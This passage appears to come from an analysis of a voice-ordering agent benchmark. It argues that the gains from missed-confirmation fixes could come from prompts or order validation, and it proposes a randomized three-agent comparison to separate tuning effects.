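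Missed confirmations are also among the easier faults to fix without changing a model. A developer can tell the agent to repeat every order and ask how the customer will collect it. The ordering software can also reject any order that lacks a pickup method, so the agent has to ask for one. If the OpenAI agent had neither safeguard, a developer might have achieved much of the 32-point gain in an afternoon by adding them. Dead air is harder to remove with instructions, so the smaller gain, from 66% to 88%, is probably better evidence for Prism.

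To separate these effects, Revmo would have to randomly assign calls to three agents with the same instructions and tools: Prism before tuning, Prism after tuning, and a named OpenAI model. The existing comparison lacks the untuned Prism, which Rime already has.
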